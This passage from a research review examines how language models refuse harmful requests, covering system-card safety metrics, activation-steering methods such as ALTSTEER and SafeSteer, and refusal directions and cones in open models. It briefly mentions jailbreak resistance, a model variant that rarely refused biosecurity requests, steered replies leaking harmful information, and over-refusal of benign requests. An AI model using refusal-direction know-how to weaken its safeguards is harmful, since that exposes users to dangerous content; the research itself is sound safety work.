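Developers have published many safety scores since then, but most count refusing and redirecting together. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), all the GPT-5 models use safe-completions, and OpenAI credits the method for GPT-5's gains over GPT-4o on requests for illicit advice. The card's main metric is the share of replies that do not violate policy, so a hard refusal, a redirection and a harmless partial answer all count as successes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) uses the same metric, and the largest model scored between 0.71 and 0.99 depending on the category. By September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) had a section titled "Safe Completions", with a part on agents. The main metric in xAI's *Grok 4 model card* (2025) is the share of requests the model answered when it should have refused, which also sorts replies into only two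 groups.

Reports on particular problems also focus on whether the model refuses. Mowshowitz notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) that OpenAI adjusted GPT-6.2's refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after finding that the model had become less resistant to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safeguards). SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant that rarely refused requests in one biosecurity test when separate safety filters were off, and an updated variant, which OpenAI supplied later, that refused them all. A vector built from the early variant's refusals might therefore describe the updated variant poorly.

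Safeguards outside the model complicate the counts further. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the model's classifiers still block some benign or borderline uses, though with fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch. Such a block may look like a refusal to a user, but it doesn't show how the model would have replied.

No developer appears to have published separate rates for hard refusals, redirections and partial answers. The best figures come from smaller open models. Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ALTSTEER*, measured how often two models refused harmful requests, how often they offered an alternative, and how often they did both:

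| Model | Set of harmful requests | Refused | Offered an alternative | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | AdvBench | 93.5% | 12.9% | 12.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | BeaverTails | 74.9% | 37.1% | 34.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | AdvBench | 99.2% | 96.0% | 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | BeaverTails | 81.4% | 83.2% | 78.5% |

The judge, GPT-4o, also counted an explanation of why the request was harmful as an alternative. Even so, the two models clearly differed on AdvBench, where about one in seven of Llama's refusals came with an alternative, compared with nearly all of Qwen's. The rest were hard refusals, which therefore make up most of Llama's refusals but almost none of Qwen's.

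The table also shows that these models seldom offer an alternative without refusing, so most of their redirections are also refusals. These refusals tend to be blunt and to come early. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models word their refusals, 90 percent of refusals were explicit, and only 3 percent opened with an explanation before refusing.

### How ALTSTEER works

Kwon and colleagues wanted to make a model redirect without retraining it. They first checked how often earlier steering methods produced "template refusals", short stock replies such as "I can't answer that." These were common on all the harmful benchmarks because most of the methods controlled only whether the model refused. Their own method, ALTSTEER, uses one vector for refusing and another for what follows the refusal.

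The refusal vector comes from harmful requests in BeaverTails, sorted by whether the unsteered model refused or complied. It is the centroid of the requests the model refused minus the centroid of those it complied with, both taken at the last token before the reply. Both groups contain harmful requests, so harmful subject matter should mostly cancel.

The alternative vector is computed from requests that the model refuses, run with two system prompts (instructions placed before the user's message). Under the first, the model had to refuse in a short sentence, explain why the request was unsafe and suggest one safe alternative. Under the second, it had to refuse in a short sentence and add nothing. The alternative vector is the centroid of the explained refusals minus the centroid of the simple ones, again at the last token before the reply.

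Next, they removed the part of the alternative vector that lies along the refusal vector:

v′ = v_alt − (⟨v_alt, v_ref⟩ / ⟨v_ref, v_ref⟩) v_ref

If v_ref is (4,0) and v_alt is (1,4), the fraction is 4/16, and v′ is (1,4) − (1,0) = (0,4). This step always makes v′ perpendicular to v_ref, so the right angle is not evidence that the model itself separates refusing from redirecting.

ALTSTEER steers only when the request's activations point along the refusal vector on average across layers, a trigger that Kwon and colleagues found more stable than two earlier ones. It then adds both vectors at every step of the reply, with changing strengths. For Llama, the strengths at token i are

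refusal: 1.5 × (1 − √(i/512))

alternative: 1.0 × (1 + √(i/512))

where 512 is the maximum length of a reply in tokens. They start at 1.5 and 1.0, reach 0.75 and 1.5 by token 128, and would end at 0 and 2. The reply begins with a strong push to refuse, which gives way to a push toward explaining and offering alternatives.

### What ALTSTEER changed

On AdvBench, the share of Llama's replies that both refused and offered an alternative rose from 12.9 to 79.0 percent. The refusal rate hardly moved, from 93.5 to 92.3 percent. Kwon and colleagues also measured leakage, the share of replies with an alternative that gave away harmful information. Across four sets of harmful requests, they found:

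| Model and steering | Offered an alternative | Leakage among those | Offered a safe alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, unsteered | 24.5% | 8.6% | 22.4% |
| Llama, refusal vector only | 24.4% | 5.5% | 23.0% |
| Llama, alternative vector only | 66.6% | 24.9% | 50.0% |
| Llama, ALTSTEER | 74.6% | 18.0% | 61.1% |
| Qwen, unsteered | 89.8% | 6.1% | 84.3% |
| Qwen, ALTSTEER | 90.3% | 8.0% | 83.1% |

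For Llama, safe alternatives nearly tripled, but harmful leaks grew even faster. Replies with a leaking alternative rose from about 2 percent to about 13 percent of all replies (the product of the first two columns). A developer might reasonably prefer the hard refusals. For Qwen, which already redirected most of the time, ALTSTEER slightly reduced the share of safe alternatives.

These figures depend on GPT-4o's judgment of which replies offer an alternative and which contain a leak. It agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 91 percent of replies for alternatives and 98 percent for leaks. GPT-4o-mini judged leakage more strictly and put ALTSTEER's rate of safe alternatives at 51.9 percent, still above the 29.9 percent of the best earlier method.

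ALTSTEER did little damage on harmless tasks, partly because its trigger seldom fires on harmless requests. Llama complied with 93.6 percent of the requests in XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, with or without steering. Its score on competition mathematics went from 31.8 to 32.2 percent, and on grade-school mathematics from 74.6 to 74.3 percent. Qwen's compliance on XSTest fell from 96.8 to 95.2 percent, while its mathematics scores rose slightly. Results were weaker for Mistral 7B, which refused fewer than half of the harmful requests without steering. The share of its replies that refused and offered an alternative rose from 38 to 49 percent on one set and from 42 to 43 percent on another, while its XSTest compliance fell from 99.2 to 95.6 percent.

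### A vector for redirecting, or for an instruction?

The researchers recorded the activations used to compute the alternative vector before the model had written anything, and the two versions of each request differed only in the system prompt. The vector is therefore the average effect of reading one instruction instead of the other, rather than the difference between a redirection and a hard refusal. It probably includes some preparation to redirect, since steering with it produces redirections, but it may also include a general tendency to write more or traces of the instruction's wording.

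Kwon and colleagues tested whether the wording mattered by building the vector from three different pairs of instructions. On MaliciousInstruct, a set of 100 harmful requests, the share of replies that refused and offered an alternative was 92, 91 and 80 percent, against 16 percent without steering. The effect doesn't depend on one phrase, although wording matters somewhat. But in all three pairs, one instruction asks for a longer and more detailed reply than the other, so the test doesn't show whether the vector represents redirecting or just elaborating. A useful control would be a vector built from harmless requests, with one instruction asking for a one-sentence answer and the other for an answer with reasons and a suggestion. If that vector produced as many redirections, the original vector would have little to do with safety.

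In another comparison, they also used plain instructions, telling Llama to rewrite any bare refusal and add a safe guideline. This matched or beat ALTSTEER on all four sets of requests, though it took an average of 1.6 model calls per request. Llama can evidently redirect when instructed to, and the alternative vector may mostly be another way to prompt this behavior.

### Steering toward safe content without refusing

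*A Simple Yet Effective Method for Non-Refusing Context Relevant Fine-grained Safety Steering* (Ghosh, Bhattacharjee et al., 2025) presents SafeSteer, a method meant to avoid refusals altogether. It has a separate vector for each category of harm, such as hate speech or terrorism. Each vector is the mean activation over safe texts minus the mean over unsafe texts in that category, and SafeSteer adds it at one layer while the model writes. In one example, a user asks for insults for someone who is pale. The unsteered model lists some, while the steered model answers without refusing, suggesting that the user tell a pale friend to get some sunlight or ask "Are you okay?"

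The method made replies much safer in models that rarely refused. With ordinary harmless instructions as the safe texts, the share of unsafe replies from Llama 3 8B fell from 92.5 percent to zero for hate and violence, and from 80 percent to zero for physical harm. Helpfulness, which a separate model scored from 0 to 4, rose from 1.01 to 1.22 for hate and violence but fell from 1.25 to 0.95 for physical harm. Coherence fell in both categories. Harmless instructions cover different topics from harmful requests, so the vector may work partly by changing the topic of the reply, much like the vectors that Xenos and colleagues built, which carried a lot of topic information.

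SafeSteer is less distinct from refusal than its aim suggests. In one variant, Ghosh and colleagues kept only the safe examples whose replies contained some form of refusal, because this helped the steered model stay on topic. Their main tables report unsafe replies and text quality, but not how often the steered models refused.

Kwon and colleagues counted refusals when they tested SafeSteer on Llama 3.1, which refuses most harmful requests by default. The refusal rate on AdvBench was 93.8 percent with SafeSteer and 93.5 percent without it. The share of replies that refused and offered an alternative rose only from 12.9 to 15.0 percent. Results were similar on two other sets, though on MaliciousInstruct that share jumped to 92 percent, and they don't explain why. On most of this evidence, pushing a model toward safe content changes what it says if it was going to comply, but has little effect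 if it was going to refuse.

### Rivals or parts of one reply?

If moving toward redirecting means moving away from refusing, the two have positions like (4,0) and (0,4). If they are instead built from parts that one reply can combine, a redirection contains the refusal and adds an alternative, which puts it at (4,4).

With equal numbers of each, the mean-difference vector in the second case is

v = ½(4,0) + ½(4,4) = (4,2)

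The average has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with the hard refusals' vector and 0.95 with the redirections' vector, compared with 0.71 for both if they are rivals. The two may still form separate groups, because (4,0) and (4,4) are 4 units apart and a tight cloud around each would leave a gap between them. But the average now keeps everything they share and loses only half of the alternative.

The best evidence for distinct groups comes from *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026), which finds separate basins for refusing and complying in Llama 3 8B. A basin is a region where the model tends to correct small disturbances to its activations. Steering only the first token of a reply to a harmless request was enough to move the activation into the refusal basin. But these basins separate refusal from compliance, so redirections could have a third basin or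 share the one for refusals.

Kwon and colleagues provide better evidence on redirection by testing nine combinations of ALTSTEER's two starting strengths on Llama. With the alternative strength fixed at 1.0, raising the refusal strength from 0.5 to 2.0 increased refusals from 78.1 to 85.4 percent and barely changed alternatives, which went from 72.1 to 73.0 percent. If the two behaviors competed, raising the refusal strength should have reduced alternatives. The earlier table also suggests that they don't compete, since adding the refusal vector to the alternative vector raised alternatives from 66.6 to 74.6 percent.

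A push toward alternatives can make refusals less frequent, but a strong enough push to refuse largely offsets this. With the refusal strength fixed at 0.5, raising the alternative strength from 0.5 to 1.5 cut refusals from 84.6 to 72.4 percent. With the refusal strength at 2.0, the same change cut them only from 87.2 to 82.7 percent.

Training data can also separate the parts of a refusal. To study over-refusal, *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) divides safety replies into a refusal statement and a rationale, then builds training examples with only the statement, only the rationale, or both. A rationale isn't the same as a safe alternative, but the rationale-only examples remove the refusal statement while keeping the rest of the reply.

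Overall, the evidence favors the view that refusing and offering an alternative are parts that can combine, at least in the replies themselves. This is better for averaging than if refusals and redirections were two separate groups, but perhaps not by much. The average of equal numbers of hard refusals and redirections contains the alternative at half strength, which may have little effect. When Kwon and colleagues set the alternative vector's starting strength to 0.5, between 28 and 34 percent of replies offered an alternative, depending on the refusal strength. At 1.0, between 72 and 75 percent did.

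Their refusal vector may itself average together refusals that offer an alternative and refusals that don't. They built it from BeaverTails requests, and nearly half of Llama's refusals on a test sample from that dataset offered an alternative, so the refused requests behind the vector were probably split about evenly. Yet steering with this vector alone barely changed the rate of alternatives, which was 24.4 percent with steering and 24.5 percent without. Perhaps averaging halved the part of the vector that promotes alternatives and left it too weak, or perhaps the model's activations before the reply don't show whether it will offer an alternative.

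### One reply may pass through both states

Both readings may be right, but on different timescales. A whole reply can both refuse and redirect, while each token in it belongs mainly to one or the other. Kwon and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between Llama's activations and the refusal vector during 200 steered replies. The similarity began at about 0.08 to 0.10, during phrases such as "I can't provide". It crossed zero around token 25, where phrases such as "However, I can provide information on" tended to appear, and then settled near −0.05.

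The steering was moving from refusal to alternatives during these replies, so the researchers present the shift as consistent with their schedule rather than as proof of how it works. Unsteered redirections from Qwen would be a better test. If they shift in the same way, an average over early tokens would make redirections look like hard refusals, and one over later tokens would make them look like a different behavior. An average over the whole reply would mix the two states even if every reply included were a redirection.

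Results from other schedules hint at how much the order matters. With the trigger off, the normal schedule made Llama refuse and offer an alternative in 96 percent of replies on MaliciousInstruct and 80 percent on another set, JailbreakBench. Reversing the order still gave 79 and 72 percent. Constant strengths gave 83 and 53 percent. Two vectors at constant strengths add up to a single fixed vector, which is also what averaging produces, so one vector can produce both behaviors in the same reply, though less reliably than the normal schedule.

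The worst schedule used only the refusal vector for the first sentence and only the alternative vector after that. It gave 11 and 12 percent, about the same as no steering. Perhaps a model that has just completed a bare refusal is likely to end its reply. If so, it has to start preparing the alternative while still refusing, which again suggests that refusing and redirecting overlap.

### The experiment that would settle it

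No published study appears to compare a model's activations during hard refusals and safe redirections of the same requests when the model gives both without special instructions. Such a study would be fairly simple to run on an open model.

The researchers would choose borderline requests and sample perhaps a hundred replies to each, always with the same system prompt. People would then label each reply as a direct refusal, a refusal with an explanation, a redirection, partial compliance or full compliance. These labels come from *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of how users perceive refusals. Labeling explained refusals separately would avoid the broad definition of "alternative" in the ALTSTEER results. Comparing replies to the same request would also control for the reason for refusing, which matters because refusals in different categories have different directions, as *There Is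 More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports.

The researchers need to choose carefully which token's activations to compare. If a hard refusal and a redirection in response to the same request both begin "I can't help with that", their activations are identical up to the end of that sentence. The researchers could test whether the activation at that point predicts, across requests, how often the model goes on to redirect. They could then compare the two kinds of reply directly from the point where the wording differs.

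They would also need to rule out differences in length and style. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compares two kinds of refusal using 213 matched sets of four prompts, with control prompts to measure how much similarity comes from shared templates. A similar test could use short and long answers to harmless requests as controls. If moving from a hard refusal to a redirection shifts the activations in the same way as moving from a short answer to a long one, the shift is mostly due to length.

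One number would then help to decide between the two readings. Let n, r and d be the centroids of compliant replies, hard refusals and redirections, and compute

f = ⟨d − n, r − n⟩ / ‖r − n‖²

The quantity f is the fraction of the move from complying to refusing that a redirection also makes. It is 0 when redirections are at (0,4) and 1 when they are at (4,4). The researchers should also plot individual activations along the line from r to d, because f compares only centroids and can't show whether a gap separates the groups.

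Finally, the researchers could steer hard refusals by d − r on new requests. If redirecting adds to refusing, the model should offer alternatives more often while its refusal rate stays level. If redirecting replaces refusing, refusals should fall as alternatives rise. They would also have to measure leakage, since a model that stops refusing may start to comply.

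## Do refusals made for different reasons share one direction?

A chatbot can also refuse for different reasons. Suppose the person kept awake by the neighbor's dog sends three requests to a text-only chatbot. It might decline to suggest a sedative to put in the dog's food because that is dangerous, then decline to listen to a recording of the barking because it can't process sound. If the person then types only "How do I make it stop?", it might ask what "it" is. A researcher collecting refusals could group all three replies together because none of them does what the user asked.

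Early results suggested that a model's reason for refusing might not matter much. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters and found in each a single direction that largely governed whether it refused harmful requests. They offered this as an existence proof and left open what the direction represents. Researchers still build refusal directions in much the same way. For example, *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) subtracts the mean over all the prompts a model answered from the mean over all those it refused.

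### Eleven kinds of non-compliance

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues built a separate direction for each of eleven kinds of non-compliance. Six concern safety or policy, such as hate speech, help with crimes, and professional advice the model isn't qualified to give. Another four have little to do with safety and cover requests that treat the model as a person, require abilities it lacks (such as transcribing audio), are incomplete, or are too ambiguous to answer. They call the eleventh over-refusal, but the refused prompts used to build its direction are the unsafe prompts in XSTest, so it is better seen as a seventh safety category.

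Each direction is the mean activation over 32 prompts that call for non-compliance minus the mean over 32 harmless prompts, with activations taken at or near the end of each prompt. The models were Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and an older 7B Qwen model.

In Gemma, the cosine similarities between the eleven directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6 and ranged from −0.06 to 0.92. The directions formed two clusters, one with the seven safety categories and one with the other four. Averaging the published values gives 0.71 for pairs within the safety cluster, 0.64 for pairs within the other cluster and 0.42 for pairs across the two. Sampling error can't explain the differences, because directions built from different prompts in the same category had average similarities of 0.96 to 0.99.

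The mean cosine similarity over all 55 pairs is 0.55. For eleven groups, the formula for averaging many directions then gives a cosine similarity of 0.77 between the average direction and a typical category. Refusal is much closer to the partly aligned case than to the case of eleven directions at right angles. But the average doesn't represent every category equally well. If all eleven directions have the same length and weight, its cosine similarity is 0.91 for help with crimes but only 0.60 for incomplete requests. The average lies closer to the seven safety categories because they outnumber the other four.

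### How a shared pile makes directions look alike

These similarities partly come from the way the directions were built. Ten of the eleven subtract the mean of harmless prompts from the same pool. If a₁ and a₂ are the centroids of two categories and b is the centroid of the harmless prompts, the two directions are

d₁ = a₁ − b and d₂ = a₂ − b

Suppose the two categories have nothing special in common, so that the three centroids are equally far apart and form an equilateral triangle. The directions d₁ and d₂ are the two sides that meet at b, so the angle between them is 60 degrees and their cosine similarity is 0.5. Subtracting the mean of prompts about chess from the means of prompts about cooking and taxes would give the same result. A cosine similarity of about 0.5 is therefore no evidence of a common refusal mechanism.

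Values well above or below 0.5 are more informative. If d₁ and d₂ have equal lengths and a cosine similarity of c, the distance between the two categories is √(2(1 − c)) times their distance from the harmless prompts. At the safety cluster's average of 0.71, this factor is 0.76, so safety categories are closer to one another than to harmless prompts. At the average of 0.42 between clusters, the factor is 1.08, so a request to transcribe audio and a request for help with a crime are about as far from each other as either is from an ordinary question.

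The source of the prompts also seems to matter. All four non-safety categories come from one dataset, CoCoNot, and so does one of the seven safety categories. That safety category has an average cosine similarity of 0.64 with the four non-safety categories, while the other six average 0.38 with them. Joad and colleagues point out that the clusters don't follow the datasets, and this category falls in the safety cluster. Still, some of its similarity to the other CoCoNot categories probably comes from how the dataset's prompts are written.

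Directions built from separate sets of prompts don't have this built-in similarity. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) compares a direction for politically sensitive content with one for safety. In four of five models, their cosine similarity did not exceed 0.07 at any layer, and editing the political direction didn't disrupt safety behavior. An earlier version of the analysis, which used only eight pairs of safety prompts, had suggested that the two directions converged in the middle layers. With 120 pairs, the overlap disappeared in those four models.

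### Does it matter which direction one steers along?

Joad and colleagues next steered the models toward refusing along each of the eleven directions, using 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. A classifier called WildGuard judged which replies were refusals. In Gemma, the results were nearly identical across directions, with refusals of 92 to 100 percent of the harmful prompts and 93 to 100 percent of the harmless ones. Most directions also gave similar results in Llama and Qwen, but the direction for incomplete requests raised refusals of harmful prompts to only 65 percent in Llama and 50 percent in Qwen. Joad and colleagues conclude that all the directions act as a single control knob for refusing.

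But a model that refuses almost everything can't reveal much about differences between directions. Any vector strong enough to make the model refuse every prompt would score the same, however it did so. An appendix reports weaker settings, and averaging its results within each cluster gives a clearer comparison:

| Model and strength | Directions | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
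|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, no steering | None | 44.0% | 26.0% |
| Llama, strength 1 | Seven safety | 58.0% | 31.3% |
| Llama, strength 1 | Four other | 50.5% | 31.5% |
| Gemma, strength 30 | Seven safety | 97.7% | 64.7% |
| Gemma, strength 30 | Four other | 93.5% | 38.5% |
| Gemma, strength 60 | Four other | 96.8% | 63.3% |

The Gemma results mostly support the idea that the directions all act as a single control on refusal. At the same strength, the safety directions cause many more over-refusals than the other four. But doubling the strength of those four produces almost the same refusal rates as the safety directions, about 97 percent for harmful prompts and 64 percent for harmless ones. The two clusters seem to produce the same trade-off and differ only in the strength needed to reach it. The test isn't very sensitive, though, because refusals of harmful prompts are already close to their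 maximum.

Llama is further from that limit, and its directions differ. Both clusters raise refusals of harmless prompts by about 5 points, but the safety directions raise refusals of harmful prompts by 14 points and the others by 6.5, which makes the safety directions about twice as selective. With 100 harmful prompts, the difference between any two directions could be chance, but every safety direction produced a higher refusal rate (at least 56 percent) than any of the others (at most 55 percent).

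The unsteered models' refusal rates are uncertain. Joad and colleagues chose the test prompts so that these models would refuse exactly half of each kind, yet their table gives 44 and 26 percent for Llama. For Gemma, the weakest steering toward refusal left over-refusals at 20 to 29 percent. Steering toward refusal is unlikely to have halved them, so Gemma's real starting rate was probably well below 50 percent too. It is therefore safer to compare directions with each other than with the unsteered model.

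The shared set of harmless prompts may help explain why the directions act as a single knob. Each direction leads away from requests that the model should simply answer, so adding any of them makes a prompt look less like such a request, and that may be enough to produce a refusal. The overlap that comes from how the directions were computed can therefore affect the model's behavior, even though it is poor evidence that the model groups the eleven categories together.

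### What changes is the reason given

Joad and colleagues read the refusals and found that the direction affected how the model refused. In one test, they asked the model how to steal money from an old lady. Steering along the direction for incomplete requests made it reply that it didn't understand and needed more context. Steering along the direction for unsupported requests made it reply that it had no body to steal with, and steering along most of the safety directions made it reply that stealing is wrong or illegal.

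To measure this, they steered each model on 25 harmful prompts that it already refused, and a language model sorted the replies by the reason they gave. All seven safety directions produced mostly safety reasons in all three models, but that is what one would expect for harmful prompts anyway. The other four directions are a better test. Their most common results were:

| Steering direction | Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
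|---|---|---|---|
| Treating the model as a person | Inability, 100% | Safety, 48% | Safety, 64% |
| Unsupported requests | Inability, 100% | Unclear request, 40% | Inability, 84% |
| Incomplete requests | Unclear request, 76% | Unclear request, 60% | No refusal, 60% |
| Ambiguous requests | Inability, 92% | Safety, 48% | Inability, 80% |

In Gemma, all four directions replaced the safety reason for refusing with another, including for plainly harmful requests. In Llama and Qwen, only two of the four did so while the model kept refusing. The claim that the direction sets the reason is therefore well supported for Gemma but only partly supported for Llama and Qwen.

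The reasons might also come from the subject matter of the prompts, since people ask a chatbot to transcribe audio and to help with crimes in different contexts. Joad and colleagues found that each of the eleven categories covered many subjects, and that politics and law appeared in all of them. They also had a language model rewrite the 32 prompts behind a direction to keep their subject but invite another kind of refusal, then rebuilt the direction and steered Gemma with it on 50 harmful prompts. Rewriting safety requests as requests beyond the model's abilities raised the number of refusals that cited inability from 6 to 26. The other five rewritings had little or no effect. Three of them, which turned other requests into safety requests, raised the number of refusals that cited safety from 26 to between 30 and 33, which could be chance. So in at least one case, the reason can change while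 the subject stays the same.

### A shared core with specialized features

Joad and colleagues explain these results by breaking the activations into features with sparse autoencoders. For each category, they ranked the features in Gemma by how much more often each was active on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones, and kept the top 1,000 of 16,384. At the layer they used for steering, 893 features appeared on all eleven lists, and only about 1,170 appeared on any list.

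They call the shared features a core and the rest a tail, which includes features for harassment, crime instructions and audio transcription. In this picture, the direction for category j is

dⱼ = s + tⱼ

where s is the core and tⱼ is the category's own tail. If the tails are at right angles to the core and to one another, and all have the same length, the cosine similarity between any two categories is the core's fraction of the squared length. An average of 0.55 would mean that a little over half of each direction is core. Part of that core comes from subtracting the same harmless mean, since −b appears in almost all of the directions.

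Some evidence suggests that the top features affect refusal. Steering with the average of just ten features' directions also raised refusals, while ten random features had a much weaker effect. The near-total overlap between the long lists is less convincing. A sparse autoencoder has few active features at one token position, so a small set of prompts may have fewer than 1,000 features that separate refused prompts from answered ones. The rest of each list would then be features with scores near zero, and two lists could share these just because the ranking breaks ties in the same order. Overlap among the top ten or fifty features would measure the core better.

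The meaning of the shared features isn't clear either. GPT-4 labeled them from the prompts that activated them most. Given examples from all the datasets, it described one feature as detecting requests with missing input. It described the same feature as malware and doxxing when given only crime prompts, and as the translation of attached media when given only unsupported requests. The feature might represent something general that all these prompts share, such as a request the model can't or won't fulfill, or the labels might mostly reflect the examples GPT-4 was given.

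### Not knowing and not being willing

*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* avoids the problem of the shared pile. Son, Kim and colleagues compared refusals due to lack of knowledge with refusals on safety grounds, and gave each kind its own matched controls. One of their 213 sets of four prompts would look like this:

- a question about the phone number of a character in a novel, which the model can't answer
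- the same question about a named neighbor, which it shouldn't answer
- the same question about the Library of Congress, as the control for the first
- the same question about the apartment building's management office, as the control for the second

They kept only the sets on which all six of their models refused the first two prompts and answered the other two. Three of the models were ordinary versions of Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. The other three were copies that they trained further, first to decline questions beyond the models' knowledge and then unsafe ones.

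For each kind of refusal, the direction is the average difference between the refused prompts and their own controls. Because each kind has its own controls, unrelated directions would have a cosine similarity near 0, instead of 0.5. The measured similarities peaked at 0.70 to 0.79, between a quarter and halfway through the models, and stayed fairly high in later layers. Two newer models, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, gave 0.78 and 0.72. A second set of 125 matched examples, based on XSTest, gave 0.76 for the Qwen model.

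This is much better evidence of a shared component than the cosines between Joad and colleagues' directions, though matched prompts can share something other than refusal. In the phone number example, both edits replace an individual with an institution. If many of the sets do this, both directions will include the difference between asking about a person and about an office. Researchers could control for this by making the same replacement in questions that the model answers either way, such as a question about a famous author and one about a public library.

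Son and colleagues also divided each direction into a common part and a specific part. They scaled both directions to length 1 and took the direction halfway between them as the common one. The common parts had lengths of 0.92 to 0.95 and the specific parts 0.32 to 0.39. These lengths follow from the cosine similarity c between the two directions, as √((1 + c)/2) and √((1 − c)/2), so they add no evidence beyond the cosine similarities. Even two directions at right angles would have common parts of length 0.71.

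The division does, however, make the effect of averaging easy to see. The halfway direction is the average of the two directions. Their specific parts are exact opposites, one pointing toward lack of knowledge and the other toward safety, so an equal average cancels them and keeps only what the two kinds of refusal share.

### One cosine, two different rates of transfer

Probes transferred better from safety refusals to knowledge refusals than the reverse, a difference that cosine similarity can't show because it is symmetric. Son and colleagues trained a probe to separate safety refusals from their controls, and it was 80 to 86 percent accurate on knowledge refusals. A probe trained on knowledge refusals was only 58 to 63 percent accurate on safety refusals, where guessing would score 50 percent. The gap was similar in the newer models, in the second dataset and in models trained on the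 two kinds of refusal in the opposite order.

An invented example shows how this can happen. The controls are all at (0,0), the safety refusals at (3,0) and the knowledge refusals at (3,3). The first coordinate, x, represents what the refusals share, and the second, y, represents a cue that the subject of the question doesn't exist. The directions from the controls to the two kinds of refusal have a cosine similarity of 0.71, which is within the measured range. A probe with its boundary halfway between the controls and the safety refusals labels a prompt a refusal when x > 1.5, so it also catches the knowledge refusals. A probe built the same way from the knowledge refusals labels a prompt a refusal when x + y > 3. The safety refusals lie exactly on that boundary, so if they vary around (3,0), the probe misses about half of them.

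Son and colleagues similarly suggest that safety refusals rely more on the shared component, while knowledge refusals have a larger part of their own. A simpler explanation is that the knowledge probe could be detecting the invented people, books or medicines in its prompts rather than refusal. That would also explain why it was 95 to 96 percent accurate on its own kind of refusal, compared with 82 to 86 percent for the safety probe. Some of the poor transfer may also come from the threshold, which they didn't adjust when they tested each probe on the other kind of refusal. AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, would show whether the direction itself transfers poorly.

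In either case, a pooled average can be worse at detecting one kind of refusal than the other. In the invented example, the average of the two centers, (3,0) and (3,3), is (3,1.5). A prototype probe that stores this average and the origin still labels both centers correctly, but the safety refusals are closer to the boundary.

### When the reason takes shape

Son and colleagues describe refusal as "commit-then-specify", meaning that the model first commits to refusing and the reason is determined later. They took the component specific to knowledge refusals at the last layer and measured how far each kind of refusal moved along it at every earlier layer. Both kinds of refusal stayed near zero through most of the model and separated sharply in the final layers.

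Some of this pattern comes from the method. The separation at the last layer follows from how the reference direction was defined, and a model could represent the reason earlier in some other direction. When the measurement was repeated with reference directions from other layers, the separation was still concentrated toward the end. But the specific parts already had lengths of 0.32 to 0.39 at the layer where the two directions agreed most, and the gap in transfer was present from early layers. The model seems to represent some information about the reason early on and turn it into something closer to words in the late layers.

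Results from the logit lens support the last point. This method applies the model's final output step to a direction to show which words the direction makes more likely. In the further-trained Llama, the common direction favored "sorry" and "regret" over "yes" and "sure". The difference between the two refusal directions separated words such as "presently" from words such as "illegal" and "privacy".

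Steering gave weaker evidence. Adding either of the full directions made the models refuse more of the harmless controls, much more in the further-trained Llama and slightly more in Gemma. For the specific parts, Son and colleagues show replies to only one matched pair of prompts. In those replies, the knowledge part led to more talk of uncertainty and the safety part to more talk of harm. They don't report how often this happened across many prompts, so the counts from Joad and colleagues remain the best evidence that steering can change the reason for a refusal.

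### A cone of refusal directions

The results so far come from averages, one for each kind of refusal. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, instead used an optimization method to search for directions that control refusal of harmful requests. They found whole regions of them, which they call concept cones. A cone contains every direction of the form

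r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ

where the b's are at right angles to one another and no λ is negative. Every direction in the cone should make the model more likely to refuse when added to its activations. They found cones of up to five dimensions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. The least effective directions in a cone became weaker as its dimension grew, and larger Qwen models supported higher dimensions than smaller ones.

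The cone helps explain why averaging works. The average of any directions in a cone is also in the cone, because averaging nonnegative combinations of the b's gives another nonnegative combination. The average of five directions at right angles along the edges of a five-dimensional cone has a cosine similarity of only 0.45 with each of them, yet it should still produce refusals. It may even do so more reliably than they do, since Wollschläger and colleagues found that directions at the edges tend to fail first.

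An average that works may still not be the best direction. At the same rate of over-refusal on XSTest, the best single direction found by search made models refuse more harmful requests than the mean-difference direction did.

Wollschläger and colleagues also tested whether directions at right angles act independently. Within a single layer they do, but later layers are not linear, and changing one direction altered how strongly the activations in those layers expressed the other. With a stricter search, they found several directions that barely affected one another, which suggests that more than one mechanism contributes to refusal. But they acknowledge that they optimized all of the directions to produce the same target replies. The cone therefore contains many ways of producing one kind of refusal, and nobody has tested whether it also contains directions for other kinds, such as a request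 for more context.

Vectors with low cosine similarity can also share a mechanism. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) compares three refusal vectors for the same layer, one made by averaging and two by training. Their cosine similarities were only 0.10 to 0.42, but the sets of connections inside the model that carried their effects overlapped by about 90 percent or more. The connections found for one vector also reproduced most of the effect of the others, whereas a random set twice as large reproduced less than 10 percent. All three vectors were for refusing harmful requests, so the result doesn't show that other refusals use the same connections. But it does mean that the average cosine similarity of 0.42 between Joad and colleagues' two clusters doesn't prove that the clusters have separate mechanisms.

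### What survives in the average

If each direction is a core plus a tail, and category j makes up a share pⱼ of the refusals, the pooled direction is

v = Σⱼ pⱼ(s + tⱼ) = s + Σⱼ pⱼtⱼ

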